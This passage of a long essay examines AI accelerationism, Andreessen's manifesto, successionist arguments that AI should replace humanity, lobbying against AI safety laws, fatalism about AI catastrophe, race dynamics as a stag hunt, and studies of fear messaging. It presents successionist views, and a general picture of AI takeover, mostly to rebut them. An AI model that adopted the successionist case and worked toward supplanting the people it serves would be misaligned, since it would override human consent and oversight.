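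The notes seem to supply that reason by changing a word. In the early steps, matter turns free energy into entropy, but by the end, civilizations are turning free energy into "utility". More utility sounds good, but more entropy isn't obviously good for anybody, and the Sun produces far more of it than any civilization.

Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument about regulation, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They say officials work with crude models of a complicated society, so their interventions often go wrong, while competing firms try many things and keep what works. They cite a theorem by the biologist R. A. Fisher, which holds that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. This is a fair case for letting many companies try many products. But variation helps a population because the failures die and the rest carry on, so the argument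 doesn't apply if one company's failure could kill everyone.

### Growth, health and the cost of delay

A much stronger argument for speed is that about 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better science might cure. Economic growth has also lifted billions out of poverty, and AI could speed up both research and growth. If so, a pause would leave some people to die or stay poor who otherwise would not, even though nobody will ever be able to identify them.

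A rough calculation shows what the disagreement over delaying AI depends on. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths. Each year of delay then means 30 million more deaths, a little under 0.4% of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only those people, a year's delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% and thinks a year of safety research would remove a twentieth of it should wait, because the risk would fall by a full percentage point. Someone who puts it at 1% and expects the year to remove a tenth of it should go ahead, because the risk would fall by only 0.1 points. Both are reasoning sensibly, and they most need to find out how much a year of delay would reduce the risk.

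The economist Charles Jones built a more careful model in "The AI Dilemma" (2024). He supposed that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, they would run the AI for 40 years, accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction to become some 55 times richer. If extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, they wouldn't run it at all. They accept much more risk when AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does.

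In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), Bostrom compared building a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something. Considering only the interests of existing people, he found that even a high chance of catastrophe could often be worth accepting. This is probably the best argument accelerationists have. But it doesn't support e/acc, because under many of his assumptions the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

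Counting future people changes the calculation. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because the universe will stay habitable for so long. Jezos and bayeslord want intelligence to spread to the stars. By Bostrom's reasoning, a few decades of caution would barely reduce what that expansion could achieve, so they should be among the people most willing to wait.

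It also isn't clear that the dangers can be separated from the benefits. The physicist and writer Nielsen (2024) worries in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. The knowledge behind new cures could also produce new plagues. A perfectly obedient superintelligence wouldn't solve this, since it would also obey a doomsday cult. Nielsen admits that he believes such recipes exist partly because of his intuition as a scientist, and he still supports science. His worry is a reason to speed up some technologies, such as vaccines, before others.

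### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The best-known accelerationist text is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who co-created the Netscape web browser and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that owns stakes in many AI companies. He had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, and 404 Media noticed that the manifesto linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that societies must grow or die. He thinks technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He also thinks free markets are the best way to direct technology, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers and no central planner could collect it. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture only about 2% of the value their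 inventions create, with the rest going to everybody else. He wants intelligence and energy to increase each other without limit, and imagines a population of 50 billion or more.

Much of this is a fairly standard defence of capitalism, and the record of the last three centuries supports a good deal of it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises accelerationists for trusting an 18th-century economic system to manage 21st-century technology. The system's age alone isn't an objection, but a more specific one applies to Andreessen's argument that markets are good because buyer and seller both benefit from a trade. Economists have long accepted that this argument fails when the trade harms somebody else, as with pollution. A company that takes a small risk with everyone's life to earn a large profit for its shareholders is an extreme case of this. Nordhaus's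 figure doesn't answer the objection, because it is an average over past inventions, none of which caused human extinction.

The most extreme claim, made by Andreessen, is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventable deaths caused this way are "a form of murder". But people who slow a technology to check its safety are trying to prevent deaths, and sometimes they succeed. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an American drug regulator, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. She couldn't have known beforehand that she was right, and on Andreessen's principle she would have been a murderer if the drug had turned out to be safe and useful.

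The line comes close to what Colin, the invented fanatic, says about people who work for AI companies. But Andreessen later writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and he doesn't call for violence. On the fanaticism test, he shows plenty of certainty but little of the other two traits.

Many people who like Andreessen's manifesto want something milder. Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* endorsed it, with reservations, as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s, then restated techno-optimism in different terms. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded in November 2023 with "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for defence. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, but thought superintelligent AI called for much more caution. Someone who wants quicker drug approvals, more power stations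 and AI tutors in schools is an ordinary supporter of progress. One way to tell moderates like Buterin from extremists is to ask what evidence would persuade them to slow down, because someone who regards every delay as murder can't name any.

Near the end, Andreessen paraphrases what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place". Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) traced the lines to Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism. Marinetti wrote that there is beauty only in struggle, and that poetry must be a violent assault on the unknown. Andreessen replaced "poetry" with "technology".

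Some readers see Andreessen's borrowing from Marinetti as a warning, because Marinetti went on to co-write the Fascist Manifesto of 1919. The borrowing alone doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, and the two men's programmes are very different. *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism* (Marinetti, 1909) glorified war as "the world's only hygiene", praised scorn for women and promised to destroy museums and libraries. Andreessen repeats none of this, and he defends markets partly because they occupy people who might otherwise raise armies.

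The borrowing from Marinetti shows that Andreessen likes to present technology as conquest, and soon afterwards he declares that "we are conquerors". He chose his source knowingly, since he names Marinetti among the "patron saints" listed at the end. A writer for the design magazine PRINT, who admired the manifesto enough to repost it, considered objecting to that choice because the Futurists wanted to destroy what earlier people had made. A love of struggle is also a poor guide to AI, whose main danger may be a fight that humans would lose.

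Andreessen left out a part of Marinetti's text that is closer to successionism. Marinetti noted that the oldest Futurist was thirty, and predicted that in ten years younger and stronger men would throw them all in the wastebasket. "We want it to happen!" he wrote. He imagined these successors coming to kill him, full of hatred and admiration.

### Replacing humanity

Andreessen doesn't want successors of that kind. He insists that machines work for people and always will. Jezos and bayeslord, by contrast, write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether future minds run on brains or chips.

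Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, collected several statements of the successionist view in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay mainly about why such ideas spread. These statements rely on quite different arguments.

Moravec said he was less alarmed than many people because he saw future machines as humanity's children, which is the idea behind his book *Mind Children*. Sutton likewise argues that people will teach AI and then let it become its own being, as they do with their children. The analogy implies that if it's good for children to outdo their parents, people who resist AI are like a father who can't bear to retire.

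This argument has some appeal, because a future in which AI systems carried on human science, art and kindness would be better than one with nobody in it. But children don't normally replace their parents by force, and they don't replace everyone else's children. Most people want their own children to inherit the future, as Kulveit points out, and a few companies would be deciding for all of them. Parents can also expect a child to share most of their emotions, because the child has the same kind of brain. An AI system trained on human writing may pick up human ways of talking without having any of those emotions.

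A successionist could reply that no generation asks the next for permission, and nobody voted on the printing press. That's true, but people who disliked the printing press survived it, and their descendants could regulate it. Consent matters more when a change is permanent and the people who object may not live through it. The objection about consent would be much weaker against a slow, voluntary change in which people chose over many generations to merge with machines or have fewer children.

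Dan Faggella, an American entrepreneur who writes about AI, appeals to moral greatness instead. He looks forward to a being that stands above humans as humans stand above rodents, and thinks it would be a waste if life on Earth never got beyond "dumb apes". He calls such a being a "worthy successor" and says it should be conscious and able to keep expanding its powers. On his view, its experiences might be richer than any human's, so favouring humans over it would be a prejudice like racism.

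Even if that were all true, it wouldn't follow that the greater being may take the lesser one's place. A person with an unusual capacity for joy has no right to his neighbour's house. Faggella's comparison with rodents is also awkward, because many people think humans treat rodents badly. Someone who wants to maximize the total value in the universe, regardless of who has it, could accept the replacement, but would need to be confident that the AI would really have the experiences.

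Scientists don't agree on what makes a brain conscious, so they can't tell whether a machine is. If machines that felt nothing replaced humanity, the universe might contain plenty of intelligent activity but no one to enjoy it. Jezos and bayeslord think this needn't worry anyone because unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but they offer no evidence for this. AI systems already beat people at chess and many other tasks, and nobody has shown that they needed consciousness to do so.

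If AI systems are or become conscious, it could be wrong to create them as servants or delete them at will. AI personas already produce appeals for rights, which will make this possibility harder to ignore. It is a reason to treat AI systems well, and perhaps to build them slowly, but a person can accept that without agreeing to let AI replace humanity.

Others defend succession by claiming that it will happen whatever anyone does. In "The future of AI is already written", Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution or wait for others to start it. This conclusion is convenient for the three, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Even if they are right about the future, something unavoidable can still be bad.

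None of these arguments shows that the AI companies are actually building would be a good successor. Kulveit observes that successionists often defend the modest claim that some handover might one day be desirable, then behave as if they had established that whatever handover happens by default will be good. It takes far more evidence to believe that a handful of companies racing each other in the 2020s will produce a wise and happy civilization of machines than to believe that such a civilization is possible. Faggella seems to see this, since he wants international governance to keep an unworthy successor from taking over. A sincere successionist would also lose very little by waiting, because a wiser humanity could still carry out the handover in a few centuries if it is a good idea, while nobody can undo one that goes wrong.

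### From Twitter to Washington

Accelerationists have a good deal of political influence, unlike successionists, who have little. In December 2023 Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced that their firm would support or oppose politicians solely according to whether they favoured an optimistic future built on technology. The next year the firm lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Donald Trump that July, and Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety within days of returning to office.

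Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so the fight moved to the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision, after governors and legislators from both parties objected. California enacted a narrower safety law, SB 53, in September. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the governor of New York signed the state's own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, the same month.

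Some of the money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

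It's hard to say how much of this e/acc caused. Investors in AI companies have a financial reason to oppose regulation, and they would probably have lobbied against it without e/acc's arguments from thermodynamics. The movement may have helped them more by making their position sound like a cause. Physics has since mostly disappeared from the public argument. Leading the Future warns that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and let China win. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. Trump repeated the argument about China in September 2026 when he replied to Amodei's call for a slower pace.

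Those arguments can be tested against evidence, unlike claims about the will of the universe. Fifty different sets of state rules could burden a small company, and a country that stopped alone might fall behind. Someone could accept both points and still support a single strict federal law, or a treaty that also binds China.

The accelerationists have also lost some allies. Altman and Musk both sided with Amodei that September, so the movement is now at odds with several of the people whose work it wanted to speed up. The AP-NORC survey suggests the movement also has little public support.

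## Fatalism and other reasons for doing nothing

Most people who have heard that AI might end the world do nothing about it. They have jobs and children, and one person's effort rarely changes much, so their inaction needn't come from an ideology. Some, though, believe nothing is worth doing because doom is certain, nobody can stop progress, rivals will build the technology anyway, AI will fix everything, or AI is only hype. Those who hold the last two views aren't fatalists, because they don't expect a disaster, but they do just as little.

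Ancient Greek philosophers discussed fatalism as the "idle argument". If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated to die, a doctor can't help, so there is no point in calling one. Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed in fate himself, replied that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor.

His reply still works with probability in place of fate. A fatalist about AI has to claim that the chance of catastrophe is the same whatever people do, and a high estimate doesn't establish that. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 95% without a treaty and 60% with one is extremely pessimistic but has a very strong reason to campaign for the treaty.

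### Doom is certain

Hardly anyone prominent argues openly for giving up. The text people most often read that way is Yudkowsky's LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the current name of the institute he co-founded.) He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and should aim to "die with slightly more dignity".

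The phrase sounds like resignation, but most of the post argues against resignation. Yudkowsky asks himself whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, and answers, "Don't be ridiculous." He measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, then

log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

and each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. Going from a 50% to a 67% chance of survival adds one bit. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% also adds one, although on an ordinary scale it looks like nothing. From any given starting point, the measure ranks projects exactly as plain probability does. It only makes small improvements feel worth having.

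*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why anyone would want such a measure. People who see no decent chance of success often do nothing instead of doing whatever has the best chance. They may lie in bed depressed, or spend their salary from a technology company on short-term pleasures. Yudkowsky offered them a goal they could still make progress on.

His critics have some evidence for their view. He called survival "unattainable" and said that he had burned himself out and was now trying a little less hard. The date also confused readers, especially because the post ends with him agreeing that it's all an April Fool's joke. A colleague later explained that this answer and the title were jokes, but the pessimism was real. The institute's staff shared that pessimism to varying degrees. In a survey about a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who responded gave estimates of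 existential risk from AI ranging from 66% to 98%.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but thought the slogan would put people off. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he noted that a web search for "dying with dignity" mostly finds terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player looks for the few cards that could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will come. Commenters objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A person who wrongly thinks he has found the only way may do something reckless.

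A better reply to certainty of doom is to deny that the odds are so bad. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Success without dignity* that humanity could avoid an AI takeover partly by luck, even without an impressive effort. He still thought people should try hard, because things could go many different ways and extra effort is worth most in that situation.

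Yudkowsky would answer that surprises in a difficult project usually make it harder. An engineer who has misunderstood rocketry is much more likely to get an explosion than a rocket that flies better than planned. That's a decent argument for pessimism, but "usually" leaves some chance of survival, which is enough for his own case against giving up.

### Nobody can stop progress

According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the belief that transformative AI must come has roots that long predate computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled and proposed a general "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable. He said that nobody could yet predict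 how it would come about, and that this wasn't important.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its most detailed form. He argues that each technology grows fast and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve, but a new one then takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He says this has been happening since the first chemical structures formed after the Big Bang. His argument resembles the e/acc argument from physics, and successionists who talk of destiny rely on a similar one.

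A past trend doesn't make the next event inevitable. As Fisher and Severini note, Bostrom made the conclusion depend on two conditions, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed. People can also affect whether a trend continues, since it consists of their own decisions to fund laboratories and build data centres.

Katja Grace, who ran the survey of AI researchers, argued in her essay "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" (2022) that societies have held back plenty of technologies that somebody wanted. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although biologists have cloned other mammals since the 1990s. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Some people think it was a mistake to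 hold back nuclear power, but that example still shows that restraint is possible.

AI is probably far more profitable than human cloning, and harder to restrict because it is a general-purpose technology, so a permanent worldwide ban looks difficult. That doesn't rule out a delay. Even if somebody will certainly build superintelligence one day, they won't necessarily do it in 2028, and people could do a lot of safety work in an extra twenty years.

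*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an unavoidable, disruptive force, but they planned quite different paths for it, so presumably at least some of those paths were choices.

The idea that AI's course is inevitable has some truth to it, because choices about a technology get harder to reverse over time. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before money, equipment and habit have built up around it. If so, the claim that it's too late to change course becomes truer the longer people act on it.

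### Rivals will build it anyway

In May 2023, at the first of six US Senate hearings on AI oversight, Senator Richard Blumenthal rejected a pause, saying "The world won't wait." Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings and their 21 witnesses, most of whom came from the technology industry. She found that participants cast rival approaches to regulation as everything from infeasible to anti-American. Opponents of the industry also argue that the world won't wait. Yudkowsky wrote in the "Dignity" post that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

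A simple game shows when this reasoning is sound. Two developers each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are symmetric, so the table gives only one developer's.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Two developers do best if both hold back, because they get a safe technology and share the benefits. In this example, that outcome is worth 4 to each. A developer who holds back alone gets nothing, one who races alone gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If a developer thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore better only if p is above 2/3.

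Now suppose each developer starts out 80% confident that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back and get 4. Then commentators persuade them that the race is inevitable, and their confidence falls to 50%. Holding back is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so both race and get 2. The commentators appear to have been right, although neither the technology nor the rewards have changed. A developer might race without believing the commentators himself, because he expects his rival to believe them.

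Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Cooperation gets harder with more hunters. If one racer is enough to ruin the outcome for those who hold back, each of five developers has to consider whether the other four will all hold back. If each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. That is just short of the two-thirds needed to justify holding back, so all five would race even though each is fairly trustworthy.

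The way to solve a stag hunt is to reassure each side that the other will cooperate. Fisher and Severini observe that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to be first, and believable signs of restraint can relieve it. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators gave each company a little more reason to expect caution from the other.

But the argument about rivals is sometimes correct. If the 3 were a 5, winning the race alone would beat sharing a safe technology. Racing would then be worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer should race even if he completely trusts the other. Optimism therefore doesn't help, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

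Enforcement can make holding back the better choice, even with a moderate penalty, if developers have some confidence in each other. If an agreement imposes a penalty F on anyone who races, a developer does better by holding back when its confidence p is above 2 − F. With a penalty of 1.5, 50% confidence is enough, and with any penalty above 2, no trust is necessary.

Enforcement of arms control treaties has ranged from weak to strong. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme after signing it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in about three years. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a data centre is computing, so a treaty on AI would be harder to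 verify.

It's hard to say which game the AI companies are playing, because the payoffs depend on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. An executive who thinks it would kill everyone, including its makers, would gain nothing by winning the race. One who thinks it would make his company or country supreme may assign winning a payoff of 5 or much more. Evidence about the risk therefore matters even to people who care only about winning.

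### AI will fix everything

Andreessen claims in his manifesto that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", and he concludes that people should build faster. Others treat a similar belief as a reason to do nothing, asking why they should bother with climate policy, or with AI safety itself, if a superintelligence will soon solve these problems.

A solution can exist without being put into practice. Doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963. It's cheap and works very well, yet the World Health Organization estimated that measles killed about 107,500 people in 2023, mostly unvaccinated young children. A more intelligent machine might invent a vaccine that needs no refrigeration. It couldn't so easily end a civil war that keeps nurses out of a province, or get a distrustful parent to agree to vaccination, unless people gave it powers that many of them would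 find alarming. The machine also has to be safe before it can fix anything, so people who count on it to solve our problems are assuming that somebody else is doing the safety work.

Some of those people have stopped working on AI safety. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in the field because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research and expected current methods to be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

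Both men know the field well, and it would be unfair to call Garriga-Alonso complacent for leaving work he thought unnecessary. He may be right, but the article's title suggests that many people think the biggest problems remain. Even Dalrymple's lower figure is a much better reason to work on safety more calmly than to stop.

### AI is only hype

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has said that "AI" is a marketing term that makes some kinds of automation sound powerful and helps companies avoid accountability. She and her co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots", which produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. As Leach recounts, Bender also objects to companies that cite the benefits of narrow, well-defined tools to justify building "everything machines".

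The scepticism has some basis. Companies exaggerate, and a former Google executive said that the company was creating God. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think people should ignore the claims about catastrophe but still address the harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance.

The best reply to the claim that AI "only predicts text" is to look at what the systems can do. In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. If predicting text is enough to prove hard theorems, the description isn't reassuring. A technology can also be hyped and still be important. British investors lost fortunes in the railway mania of the 1840s, but the railways still transformed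 the country.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see "a different fatalism" among some critical scholars, who they think treat the harms of AI as so deeply embedded in society that governing it is futile. That seems overstated as a description of the whole group. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that critical scholarship favours regulation and informed the EU's AI Act. The Distributed AI Research Institute, one of the organisations they analyse, tells people they can refuse a harmful system even when it's technically feasible.

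### Fear and efficacy

Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who saw nothing he could do to control AI, was probably right that he couldn't control it alone. Psychologists have studied what happens to people who are frightened and feel powerless.

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to fear appeals. In her account, people who receive a frightening message first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who think they can do something try to control the danger, while those who think they can't try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever raised it.

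A warning that smoking causes cancer, printed beside the number of a free helpline, gives people a threat and something to do about it. The message "AI will kill everyone, and the companies won't stop" gives them only the threat, so Witte's theory predicts that many listeners will respond with avoidance. PauseAI's rule of "Action over doom" fits the theory well, though the group may not have known about it.

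Giving people something to do clearly makes fear appeals more effective, but it is much less certain that fear without hope makes people give up. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined results from 248 samples and more than 27,000 people, mostly in health research. Fear appeals worked on average, and worked better when they included a statement about efficacy. The researchers found no conditions in which frightening people reliably backfired. However, the studies mostly concerned things one person can do, such as getting vaccinated, and individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves against superintelligence.

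Climate change is a closer comparison, since it also needs collective action. In a 2024 study in *Science Advances*, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One described the consequences of climate change in gloomy terms to stir up negative emotions. It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. Participants could also have trees planted by doing a tedious number-checking task. None of the interventions got people to do more of the task, and the gloomy one got them to do less.

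This fits the idea that gloom makes people talk more and work less, but it isn't conclusive. Several other interventions also reduced effort, so some participants may have been tired or felt they had done enough. The task was also unusual, and someone who skips it might still vote or join a protest.

In "Discourses of Climate Delay" (2020), William Lamb and colleagues sorted twelve common excuses for inaction into four groups. The group they called "surrender" includes the claim that change is impossible because it would go against human nature or established ways of life, and "doomism", the claim that catastrophe is already unavoidable. The other groups include faith that technology will solve the problem and the complaint that other countries would take advantage of any country that cut its emissions. Most of the excuses for doing nothing about AI therefore closely resemble ones used in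 climate politics. The catalogue shows that people make these arguments, but it can't show how much delay they cause.

One easy reply to climate doomism doesn't work against AI doomism. Warming is gradual, and stopping at 2.5°C is better than stopping at 3°C, so it's never entirely too late to act. People who fear extinction, which is all or nothing, can still reduce its probability, but nobody can see that probability fall, which may be why Yudkowsky felt he had to invent a unit to measure it.

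Both hopelessness and too much reassurance can discourage people from acting. *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026) cites earlier research in which distress led people to act when they had a target and believed they could succeed, but to withdraw when they thought effort was futile. Stories of progress could also reduce motivation by making the problem look solved. Campaigners apparently need people to believe that the problem is serious and unsolved, and that a group they belong to could help solve it.

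### Experiments with messages about AI

Critics such as Bender and Hanna worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which would make it another cause of inaction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, on either extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

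People who read about extinction rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing it on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently become less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses, which worried people more than extinction in every group. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

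The study is good evidence against the simple version of the worry, that each person has a fixed amount of concern and extinction uses it up. But legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space, and a study that used five headlines can't show how years of extinction stories affect the way that time and space are used.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about which messages would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Respondents saw four of the 18 messages at a time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last of the six themes.

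The researchers offer several explanations, including that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to care about a danger with no link to their own lives. The survey didn't test these, and most of the researchers work for advocacy organisations. The ranking is relative, so a message in last place may still move some people. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly.

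Their focus groups showed a more ordinary kind of fatalism. People cared a lot about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely saw it as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone like this may work hard to adapt, for example by taking evening classes, but has given up on changing what the companies or the government do.

Kestin and Soares surveyed people who had chosen to hear the bleakest message about AI. Soares gave a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about his book with Yudkowsky, and the audience answered the same questions before and after. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median estimate of existential risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Newcomers changed their estimates the most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93%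 to 96%.

Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Still, a resigned audience would hardly want to make the problem a priority. People also had to estimate the risk on the assumption that the companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so someone could answer 95% and still believe that a good treaty would bring the risk close to zero.

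*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found a similar pattern without an experiment. People who feared that AI might become uncontrollable were also more likely to worry that there was too little regulation. This correlation doesn't show that fear caused the concern, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightened people mostly give up.

Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor Kestin and Soares measured hopelessness or checked what people did afterwards. In a better test, researchers would frighten two groups equally about AI, give only one of them something useful to do, and then count the letters each group sent to politicians.

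### People who changed their plans

Reports of people rearranging their lives because of AI are anecdotal. Journalists look for striking cases, and nobody knows how common such changes are.

Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he had stopped saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Forbes reported the same year that Alice Blair, a student at MIT, had left her course partly because she thought she might not live to graduate. Nikola Jurković, a recent Harvard graduate, expected economic irrelevance more than death. He told Forbes that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at university takes a year from a short working life.

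None of them gave up. Soares runs an institute that campaigns for a halt, and Blair went to work for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. Expecting the worst changed how they spent their time and money, but they plainly thought their own efforts might matter.

Others have found that the gloom makes it harder to work. Ladish mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered because Yudkowsky constantly insisted that every plan would fail. One reader of the "Dignity" post said it had made them cry, while another said that learning the experts had no plan had finally convinced them to work on alignment.

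## Why some ideas about AI catch on

People usually pick up the views described so far from a post, a joke or a colleague's remark, and rarely by working through the arguments. Whether they pass a view on depends on much more than whether it is true.

### How selection works

Ideas change over time for much the same reasons that species do. People alter an idea when they retell it, some versions appeal to listeners more than others, and listeners copy the appealing versions closely enough to preserve what made them appealing. Kulveit's *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives the example of Black Forest cake. Cooks vary the recipe, and now that people share photos on Instagram, a version that photographs well may spread faster than one that tastes better. A recipe also has to be short enough for people to pass on.

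Suppose 100 people read that AI has perhaps a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another 100 read that AI will kill everyone. Each reader of the careful claim passes it on to 0.9 new people on average, and each reader of the blunt claim to 1.1. In the tenth round, the careful claim reaches 35 new people and the blunt one 259, regardless of which is right. Accuracy would affect the spread if people checked claims before repeating them, as they soon do with "the bridge is closed", but few people can check a claim about superintelligence.

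An idea can even spread while it ruins the people who hold it. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy more believable. By Kulveit's figures, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and about 40,000 people starved. He concludes that a belief this harmful dies out with the community that holds it, but a reader pointed out that the Xhosa outlived the belief and now number more than nine million. The story is therefore a poor model of extinction, though it still shows that a comforting idea can do enormous damage before anyone finds out it's false.

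### Kulveit's account of successionism

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* applies this way of thinking to successionism. Kulveit's starting point is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs, or doing things, that conflict with one another. If many people feel the same discomfort, a story that eases it will probably spread among them. He finds five sources of discomfort around AI:

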